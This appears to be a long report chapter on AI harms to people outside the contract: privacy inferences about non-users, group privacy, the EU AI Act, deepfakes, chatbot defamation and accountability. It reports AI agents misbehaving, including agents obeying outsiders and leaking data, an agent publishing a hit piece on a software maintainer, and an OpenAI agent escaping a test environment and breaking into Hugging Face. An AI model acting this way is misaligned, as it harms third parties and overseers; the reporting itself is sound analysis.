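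A tax matched to each person's effect on others would solve it, but they consider this impractical and propose instead that an intermediary transform each user's data to remove its correlation with other people's. That could suit a service that only wants to personalise its offers to each user. It would defeat a credit model, which exists to apply earlier borrowers' records to new applicants. Some applicants may also want the bank to predict them accurately. For example, a woman with no credit history gains if people like her repay their loans.

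### Predicting people who had not joined

In 2013 a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users. Some users then found phone numbers on their profiles that they had never given to Facebook, which had taken them from friends' contact lists (Science News, *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*). A file of such data became known as a shadow profile. A year earlier, *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) had shown that members' email contacts could reveal which non-members knew each other.

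Predictions about people who have not joined a social network are hard to test because researchers need to know the right answers. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, addressed this problem by using 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a defunct social network whose pages the Internet Archive had saved. User numbers showed the order in which people had joined, so the researchers could treat later joiners as outsiders, predict their sexual orientation from earlier members' profiles and friendships, and check the predictions against what the later joiners wrote once they joined.

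When 60 per cent of people were in the network and 90 per cent of those shared their contacts, the predictions were right for 52 per cent of outsiders who had at least one friend inside. Guessing "heterosexual man" for everyone would have done nearly as well, because heterosexual men made up 47 per cent of the users who had stated an interest. Better evidence is that predictions improved as the network grew, and that some groups lost more privacy than others. In a separate test on members who hid their orientation, accuracy beyond chance rose 12 times as steeply for gay men as for heterosexual men as more of the other members disclosed theirs.

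Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to Friendster data and added relationship status to the attributes inferred about people outside the network. The inferences were more accurate the larger the network was and the more its members tended to share their contacts, and sharing contacts revealed more about outsiders in a larger network. Garcia told Science News that this shows what a platform could do, not that any platform does it.

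Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, predicted where people lived by picking the most common city among their Twitter friends who had joined before them and used the mobile app. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km when they used random users instead of friends. They named the right city 32 per cent of the time.

The best-known figure comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017), which reports that a person's contacts provide 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy in predicting what she will write. The study covered 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. It measured how much information past posts contain about a user's next word, and used this to calculate an upper limit on how often an ideal algorithm could guess that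 word. A user's own past posts gave a limit of about 53 per cent, and the posts of eight or nine contacts gave about the same. Extrapolated to many contacts, the limit was 60.8 per cent without the user's own posts, which is 95 per cent of the 64.0 per cent reached with them.

However, strangers' posts already gave a limit of 51.2 per cent, because everybody writes common phrases and discusses the same news. Contacts supply 9.6 of the 12.8 points above that limit, or 75 per cent. The figure also concerns words rather than private facts such as income or illness. Both Twitter studies identified a person's friends from her own posts, but somebody who never joins writes none, so a platform would have to find her friends through their address books.

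Data from people someone has never met can still help a model make predictions about that person. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users in which posts by non-friends who visited the same places as a user also contained information about that user, though generally less than friends' posts did.

### Inference by language models

These studies needed a large dataset and a purpose-built method. Language models removed much of that work. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including income, location and age. The best guess matched the researchers' own reading of the profile up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The researchers had no independent record of the users' lives to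 check against. GPT-4 inferred that one writer lived in Melbourne from a remark about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers make there.

Unlike the Reddit users, the people profiled in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) need not have written anything. The study gave an agent, a language model that can search the web and plan its own steps, little more than a person's name and affiliation. Within ten minutes, the agent built profiles that were more than 90 per cent accurate, for under $3 each. Some of the material came from employers, universities and community groups, which publish things like lists of scholarship winners for harmless reasons and rarely take them down.

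An agent of this kind mostly collects what others have disclosed about a particular person, so a university could reduce the harm by deleting old pages. The bank's model infers things about the mortgage applicant from data about similar people, which it can do even if no page about the applicant exists.

### Differential privacy and the smoker

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is the standard mathematical guarantee for people whose records go into an analysis. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*,

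P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

In an old survey technique, each respondent is asked whether she has evaded tax and flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully; otherwise she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so the technique satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single answer doesn't prove whether that respondent evaded tax. But if 35 per cent of respondents say "yes", the researcher can solve 0.25 + *p*/2 = 0.35, where *p* is the proportion of evaders, and estimate that 20 per cent evade tax.

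Differential privacy is meant to allow conclusions about a population, even when those conclusions affect individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes reads the study and raises his premium. The study has harmed him, but Dwork and Roth do not count the harm as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. They add that the study may also help him if it persuades him to quit.

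Suppose a bank's records show that 1,200 of 10,000 seasonal workers defaulted on earlier loans. Removing any one worker from the records changes the 12 per cent default rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most, and a little random noise hides the difference. A seasonal worker who has never borrowed would still fail a 10 per cent cut-off, because the bank applies the group's rate to them.

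The guarantee is also weaker for groups. For *k* records the factor is e^(*k*ε), so at ε = 0.1 it is about 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. A pattern shared by a hundred people's records can therefore show up clearly in the result.

Differential privacy is a good defence against a model that memorises individual records, but protecting smokers from inferences about their cancer risk would require enough noise to hide the link between smoking and cancer. It makes more sense to set rules for how such conclusions are used, such as whether insurers may set premiums by smoking or lenders may score people by occupation. These rules can protect people who were never in the data.

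### Individual rights, group privacy and relations between people

When a company infers something an applicant didn't disclose and attaches it to her, the GDPR lets her ask to see the inference and object to its use. In a 2022 case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the Court of Justice of the EU held that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data, so the GDPR's stricter rules for such data can also cover inferences.

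When a bank scores a woman using a model built from her neighbours' records, her data rights apply only to the score. She cannot withdraw the records, which are her neighbours' to share. If she gets the bank to delete her score, the bank can calculate it again from the same model the next day. Correction does not help much either, because it can be true that 12 per cent of people like her default even if she would repay in full.

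*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, argues that protecting privacy requires looking beyond the individual. Floridi compares most people to sardines. Fishermen try to catch the shoal, so a sardine is safe only if the shoal is protected. Taylor's concerns include anonymised phone records, which can show where a community is moving without identifying anyone in it. That information would be enough for an army to attack the community. In such cases, the strongest version of the theory gives the group itself a right to privacy, in addition to its members' rights.

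In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that much of the value and harm of data comes from "horizontal" relations between people who share some feature. Data law mostly regulates the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data. For example, a picture of one man's tattoo can help the authorities classify another man as a gang member. The first man's consent does not protect the second, and paying the first man for his data would only encourage more sharing. Viljoen concludes that public institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate, taking account of everyone affected. They could ban a use even if every contributor had agreed to it, or permit a valuable use without unanimous consent.

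One objection to group privacy is that many of the relevant groups exist only inside a model. A credit model might group people who apply after midnight, own an old phone and have moved twice in three years. These people do not know that they are a group, so nobody can speak for them. Retraining the model could eliminate the group before anyone noticed it. Discrimination law may also not cover such a group, because it protects listed characteristics such as sex and ethnicity.

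The objection is strong against a right that a group must exercise for itself. It is weaker for a religious community or a trade union, whose members recognise one another and have bodies that can act for them, though leaders may want things their members do not. The objection has little force against Viljoen's approach, because a legislature can forbid lenders to consider what time someone applies, and a bank can check whether its model makes more mistakes about people who apply at night, without needing a spokesperson for those people. Duties on providers and deployers therefore look more workable than group rights for groups that exist only inside a model.

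### "Groups of persons" in the AI Act

The European Parliament tried to bring groups into the AI Act through amendments it adopted in June 2023, which Nikiforov examines in *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*. One amendment defined an "affected person" as any natural person or group of persons affected by an AI system. Another defined significant risk partly by a system's ability to affect a particular group. A new Article 29a would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the likely harm to groups and to involve their representatives.

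Nikiforov welcomed the change because AI systems can affect people whose data is in no dataset, so they cannot protect themselves by refusing consent. But he noted that Parliament did not define "group", and that it was unclear how a deployer could explain a system's logic to a group or how to seek redress.

The AI Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 applies to "affected persons", but it drops the definition of that phrase and doesn't say that it includes groups. Its definition of risk refers only to the probability and severity of harm. Some provisions still mention groups. Article 5 forbids certain kinds of social scoring of "natural persons or groups of persons", as well as some systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group. Its ban on predicting crime from profiling alone covers only predictions about individuals, although Parliament had wanted to include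 groups.

Parliament's impact assessment became Article 27, which covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. Involving those groups' representatives is now only a suggestion in the preamble. Once the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, a bank covered by Article 27 would have to consider seasonal workers as a group. Article 86 of the Act gives the right to an explanation to the individual worker whose application the bank refuses.

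## Third parties reached by outputs and actions

A third party is an affected party who is not the machine-learning system's provider, deployer or user, not someone the system is used to decide about, and not someone whose data trained it. For example, a schoolgirl may find out that a classmate used an app to turn her holiday photo into a nude picture. Unlike a mortgage applicant, who has approached the bank that scores her, the schoolgirl has not approached anyone.

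A strict reading of that definition would exclude most celebrities, because image datasets contain many photographs of them. The definition works better if we apply it to one harm at a time. An actor who objects to the use of his photographs in training is a training-data subject for that complaint, but he is a third party if he objects to a fake advertisement that shows his face.

Third parties come into contact with systems in four main ways:

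- A target is someone whom a user deliberately harms with the system, for example through fraud or a deepfake (a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person).
- A person described is someone about whom a model produces a false statement, often without anybody intending it.
- A bystander is someone physically near a machine, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car.
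- A recipient is someone to whom an AI agent does something on another person's behalf, such as sending her a message or cancelling her booking.

A fake can harm both the person it deceives and the person it depicts. Scammers used manipulated pictures of Brad Pitt to persuade a French woman that she was in a relationship with him, and she sent them $850,000 over 18 months. Even if a chatbot had written the messages, she would still have been a third party and not a user, because she would have thought she was writing to a man.

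The best-known bystander is Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. We know these details because transport accidents have official investigators, whereas most of the incidents below had none.

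### Who is harmed in reported incidents

Most of the evidence comes from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, whose editors collect press reports of AI failures. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) gathered all 499 incidents in the two databases that involved generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Two of the researchers recorded who was harmed, what kind of harm it was and what had gone wrong. If a report did not reveal whether anyone was harmed, they assumed someone was. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the case as if the advice had been wrong.

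Most of the 499 incidents harmed people or organisations that had not knowingly interacted with the system. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (40 per cent). Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as sending AI-written stories to magazines that wanted human ones. Several magazines received so many that they closed their online submissions. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 56 incidents.

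Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to the people who used or built the systems, while outsiders were mostly harmed by something a user did on purpose. Testing a model for false answers therefore mainly protects its users and does little for outsiders like the schoolgirl. Li and colleagues add that the people who gain from a generative system bear little of its risk. The subject of a deepfake was never a customer, so she can't respond by switching to another product, as a user misled by a chatbot can.

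*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, covering AI of every kind. An incident could have several harmed groups. The public suffered harm in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable individuals in 34 per cent.

An earlier study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Most of the harm in their data was not malicious.

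| Study | Incidents | Kind of AI | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velázquez and colleagues | 639 | All | The direct user, in the vast majority |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Generative only | People who had not interacted with the system, in most |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 | All | The public in 39%, users in 35% |

### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. A driver-assistance system mostly endangers the people in the car, whereas an image generator gives its user a way to harm other people. A separate study of speech generators supports their explanation, since it also found that most harms fell on people who had not interacted with the system.

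This is probably part of the answer, but Richards and colleagues also included older kinds of AI, and users did not dominate their results. Definitions may explain some of the rest. A job applicant ranked by an employer's software might count as a direct user of it, or as someone the employer uses it on. Richards and colleagues put such applicants in a separate category, "participant". A study that counted them as direct users would report far more harmed users from the same events. Coding one set of incidents under both definitions would show how much this matters.

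Neither of the newer studies measures harm to third parties in the sense used here. Li and colleagues' outsiders include whole communities, society at large, and people whose data a developer scraped. In 86 of their incidents, the fault lay in how developers had collected or used data, which means many of the people harmed were training-data subjects. Richards and colleagues use "public" for people harmed in parts of ordinary civic life they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. This group includes a man arrested after a false face-recognition match, who is a decision subject rather than a third party. They put famous people impersonated in deepfakes in a separate category.

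A larger problem is that the databases depend on the press. Suppose newspapers report one deepfake in 10 and one harmful chatbot answer in 1,000. A hundred deepfakes and 10,000 harmful answers would add ten incidents each, and a reader of the database would think the two equally common. Journalists prefer surprising events, the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English, and a few prolific volunteers submit many of its entries. Harms that build up slowly rarely appear. Some of these, such as loss of skill or dependence on a chatbot, probably fall mainly on users, so the databases may exaggerate the outsiders' share. Other missing cases would raise that share, because many people never learn that a system harmed them.

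The studies are good evidence that harm to third parties is common among reported incidents and that much of it is deliberate. They can't be used to estimate what share of all AI harm falls on third parties.

### Which victims get an answer

In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began marking reports in which a developer or deployer responded officially to an incident. Richards and colleagues checked all 163 marked reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five were official responses. The others were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians, or comments journalists had obtained from the company.

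Incidents were not more likely to get a response when it was clear who was responsible. The developer was also the deployer in 45 per cent of all incidents, which made responsibility fairly clear, but these made up only 33 per cent of the incidents with a marked response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a marked response. Four in five of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes.

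In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude pictures of more than 30 girls. The police could not recover any of the images, which made it hard to identify those responsible. Parents organised meetings, one 14-year-old victim started a charity and lobbied in Washington, and state and federal politicians promised new laws. New Jersey made such fakes a crime in 2025. That year Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Li and colleagues object that removal on request still leaves the work to the victim.

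A "response" in these figures can therefore mean that many people demanded action, not that the victim received any remedy. Outcry seems to depend on how sympathetic the victims are and how new the threat is. Harm by governments drew very little outcry. Richards and colleagues found one response in that category, about changes to the Detroit police's use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

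These cases also suggest that companies respond better when their systems harm organisations than when they harm individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. The pattern is plausible, since an organisation has lawyers and may be a business partner, but the evidence for it comes from only a handful of cases.

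### When an agent acts on someone

AI agents can send emails or change bookings without a person approving each step, so their mistakes can reach third parties directly, before anyone else has seen them. A chatbot's mistakes usually reach third parties only if the user passes them on.

Suppose two friends book a flight together, and one asks an agent to change his plans. The agent cancels both seats. The other friend gave no instruction, has no access to the agent, and may first hear of the cancellation at the airport. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) divide an action like this into seven stages. They examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other texts, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks) and noted which controls each document clearly described.

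| Stage | What the second passenger would want to know | Documents with a clear description |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Did her friend have authority over her seat? | 17 |
| Action | Which booking tool did the agent use? | 40 |
| Trace | Is there a record of what it did? | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Did someone have to approve the cancellation first? | 6 |
| Validation | Did anything independent of the agent check the result? | 4 |
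| Recovery | Can the airline restore her seat or compensate her? | 2 |
| Contestation | Can she challenge the cancellation and get a review? | 1 |

Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general paper on designing contestable AI that did not concern a running agent. Another 28 mentioned some form of challenge without explaining how it would work.

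These counts are limited because a single person did most of the coding, many of the papers were about something else, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. Shi and DiFranzo claim only to measure what the public can see. That still matters to the second passenger, who has to find the complaints procedure before she can use it. A log helps the developer fix the fault, but she cannot read it, and it does not help her board the plane.

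Third parties can also give agents orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and almost complete control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and passed libellous claims to one another. One disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret, but this did not reliably delete the secret. The experiment shows that such failures can happen but was not designed to measure how often they do.

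An agent that obeys anyone who writes to it is dangerous to its owner and the owner's contacts. But if it ignores outsiders completely, a passenger whose seat it cancelled by mistake cannot tell it about the error.

### The software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a widely used free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code, and he rejected it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of the affair, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services.

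The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent was set up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. Its owner mostly sent it messages of five to ten words and, when it reported a comment, usually told it to reply without asking first. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

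A file written in plain English defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be unpleasant. The file contained none of the tricks people normally need to get around a model's safeguards.

The attack is well documented, but whether the agent acted alone is less certain. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the post without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that its owner directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The account was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have written them, which supports the first explanation. However, the owner is anonymous, the statement may be invented, and there are no logs of the agent's activity outside the code-sharing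 site.

As Shambaugh says, who started the attack makes little difference to people in his position, since personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. It also matters less to the owner's responsibility than it may seem. Someone who gives an agent a combative character, a public blog and standing instructions to act without asking permission has created the risk, even if they didn't foresee the particular victim.

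A second falsehood about Shambaugh soon followed when the news site Ars Technica covered the affair with quotations he had never spoken or written. He reports that the site then admitted AI had fabricated them. This time he knew whom to complain to, and the site responded.

A person harmed by an AI agent may be unable to identify its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is usually split. The victim sees the message or post but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has logs linked to accounts but doesn't know which session caused the harm. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the source became clear only when its investigation and OpenAI's were connected.

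Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The model company can then search its logs for that text and find the account. The method needs an authorised body to make the request and a company willing to search, and it fails if the owner runs the model on their own computers. The owner of Shambaugh's agent had also switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did.

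### What developers tell their models about outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model, Claude, to help society and the people it works with or on behalf of, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. The Decoder explains that the "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh are Anthropic, companies that build products on the model, and users.

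Everyone else is a non-principal. Claude should treat an instruction in a stranger's email as information about the email, not as an order. But under the January 2026 text, it should also consider the interests and wellbeing of non-principals. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The document lists refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf as one of the standards of a good professional.

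OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a similar way. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority by default. The document protects outsiders mainly through specific rules. For example, a model should not disclose private information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. When the model acts in the world, it should also stay within the agreed scope and avoid unintended side effects.

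The two approaches agree on most cases. Neither would permit the post about Shambaugh, and both would treat the second passenger's complaint as a reason to stop and check. A general duty to consider outsiders covers more unforeseen situations than a rule against disclosing private information does, but it is harder to tell whether a model has complied with it.

Both documents describe how a company intends its model to behave, but a third party harmed by the model cannot enforce them. An agent's owner can also add his own instructions, as the personality file shows.

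### False statements about named people

A model can damage someone's reputation even when no user intends it to. Defamation law normally requires a false statement of fact that reaches at least one other person and harms the subject's reputation, and in the United States the plaintiff must also show fault. These requirements are awkward to apply to language models because nobody at the company providing the model wrote or read the statement.

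A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had no connection with that lawsuit. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company in the first American case of this kind to reach judgment. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had soon established that the claim was false. Walters also failed to show fault or damage.

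The Walters ruling makes sense when the reader is a sceptical journalist who checked the claim. It would be harder to apply to a summary at the top of search results, which people read quickly and tend to believe. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a summary that wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which, if proven, would be the evidence of damage that Walters lacked.

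German law may be more favourable to the person described. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, after Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as the company's own. Grok's post was public, whereas ChatGPT gave its answer about Walters to one person.

The GDPR offers a different route, because it requires personal data to be accurate whether or not anybody believed the error. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. It gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly, which made the false claim more believable. A task force of EU data protection authorities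 had concluded in 2024 that warning users about errors was not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

A requirement that outputs about people be accurate can be hard to meet. In response to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. Blocking can stop the false claim, but it may also hide true information that the person wants others to find. It can also miss the same claim in another language or in an answer to a differently worded question.

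Most people whom a system describes falsely will never complain, because they won't find out. The answer appears on someone else's screen, and another user who asks the same question may get a different one. Holmen found out because he asked about himself, and Walters because the journalist told him.

### The ban on "nudifier" apps

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned one kind of harm to third parties by adding it to the forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the whole regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

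The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Whether such a system is lawful therefore depends, unusually, on someone other than its provider or user. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that it designed the system for this purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing people. The other has three parts, all of which must be present:

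1. Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system.
2. A user can get them without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

A general image generator with no filter that undresses people in response to a simple request is therefore illegal, even if its provider never mentions nudity. A generator with good filters remains legal even if an expert occasionally defeats them, as long as the company responds. The preamble says that safeguards should match the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years.

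Openly published models are the difficult case. Li and colleagues found that wherever reports identified the model behind a nudifying tool, it was an open one such as Stable Diffusion. A developer who releases a model that produces such images only after substantial retraining would probably comply, while anyone who retrains it and offers it as an app would not. It is reasonable to put the duty on the party closest to the harm, but that party may be anonymous or outside the EU.

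The definition also excludes cartoons and realistic fakes that show no intimate parts, such as one of a colleague in a bikini. The ban does not apply to someone who edits an existing intimate picture without making it more revealing, for instance by changing the background. These limits protect clothing try-on apps, satire and art, but they can also leave humiliating fakes outside the ban.

A larger gap is that the ban probably does not cover the person who makes the picture. The AI Act prohibits deployers from using a system for this purpose, but private users are not deployers. A boy who uses an app to make a fake nude from a schoolgirl classmate's photo therefore probably falls only under criminal law, although the ban does cover the company that supplied the app. Because the girl is a child, existing EU rules on child abuse material will often apply. For adult victims, a 2024 directive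 requires member states to criminalise publishing sexually explicit fakes that are likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to do so, and the directive does not require them to punish someone who makes a fake without sharing it.

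## Accountability to people outside the contract

A schoolgirl whose classmate uses an app to make a fake nude picture of her has no contract with the company that supplied the app. An applicant who is refused a loan has no contract with the bank, or with the firms that sold the bank its data and its model. If the duty to account for a system came only from contracts, neither could make anyone explain what went wrong.

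"Accountability" is the usual word for what people outside the contract lack, but people also use it as general praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold the organisation to account. The applicant needs the mechanism, because a bank can sincerely think it has the virtue when no arrangement exists for questioning it.

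### Actor, forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about whether European institutions are accountable, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, such as a loan officer or the whole bank. The forum is a particular person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The forum need not have hired the actor or given it any power. A court can hear a claim against the bank without any prior agreement between them, so accountability does not depend on one.

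An explanation has to give reasons for what the actor did, and the actor must feel obliged to give it, so a press release doesn't count. The forum must be able to question the explanation and judge the actor's conduct, favourably or not.

Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

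Accountability in this sense concerns what an actor has already done. If the bank consults borrowers before choosing a cut-off, Bovens would call that participation. Participation may be valuable, but it does not involve judging the bank's past conduct.

Three other ideas often get mixed up with accountability. Responsibility, in the sense used here, means having caused an outcome through a faulty act. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Transparency means making information available. The bank can have any of the four without the others:

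- The bank publishes its model's inputs and error rates, but no forum examines them. It has done nothing wrong and owes nobody money, so this is transparency alone.
- An analyst carelessly sets the cut-off at 1 per cent instead of 10, and the bank refuses hundreds of sound applicants. She is responsible, but if nobody notices the mistake, nobody asks her to explain it, and the law may give the applicants no claim.
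- A statute makes the bank refund any payment its software misdirects, however careful the bank was. It pays at once and explains nothing, so it is liable without being at fault or accountable.
- An ombudsman privately asks the bank to justify a refusal, and could recommend compensation. The bank shows that the refusal was correct. It has been accountable, although it did nothing wrong, paid nothing and published nothing.

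The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability. The mistake matters to the applicant because she could be compensated and still not know whether the next bank will refuse her for the same reason.

### Why a stranger can ask for an explanation

The argument that the bank owes an account to people it has no contract with runs as follows.

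1. A wrong refusal can seriously harm an applicant, for example by costing her a home.
2. The bank can foresee this, and it can prevent many wrong refusals at reasonable cost.
3. Anyone who can foresee and reasonably prevent serious harm to another person has a duty to take care, whether or not the two have agreed anything.
4. The applicant cannot tell whether the bank took care, because the bank and its suppliers hold the evidence.
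5. A duty protects her very little if only the party that owes it can detect a breach.
6. So the bank owes an explanation to her, or to a forum that can act for her and bring consequences.

This argument rests on a duty of care, not merely on the bank's effect on someone, so it doesn't make the bank accountable to a rival lender who loses customers.

Under the fourth premise, a stranger has a greater need for an explanation because she has no contract with the bank. Unlike a company that does business with the bank, she can't bargain for the right to inspect its records. This reverses the common defence that the bank owes no explanation to people it has no contract with.

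The last two steps are easier to dispute, since a duty to take care does not always bring a duty to explain. Drivers must look out for pedestrians, but they do not have to explain their driving to each one. This works because collisions are visible and the police can investigate them. A wrong refusal, however, looks the same as a right one, so the case for requiring an explanation is strongest where a breach would otherwise stay hidden.

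Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) hold in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs in the forum. Read strictly, this would require the applicant to prove the bank's fault before she could ask about it. A credible sign of error, such as a debt in her file that isn't hers, should be enough for her to begin asking.

### Duties to strangers in negligence law

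The third premise has a long history in the law. In the nineteenth century, English and American courts often limited a supplier's duty of care to its own customer, with exceptions mostly for things like poison. In 1852, New York's highest court let a customer recover damages from the seller who had mislabeled a poison, even though the customer had bought it from a druggist.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. One wheel was made of defective wood, and when its spokes crumbled the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it. The company argued that it owed a duty of care only to its customer, the dealer. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, pointed out that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly not use the car.

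Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if its product will probably endanger people when badly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. He placed the source of this duty "in the law" rather than in the contract. He also held that Buick was responsible for the finished car and should have tested the parts. It could not rely on the wheel-maker's reputation, though the dissenting judge noted that the firm had supplied 80,000 wheels without any earlier defect of this kind. Cardozo left open whether the wheel-maker also owed MacPherson a duty.

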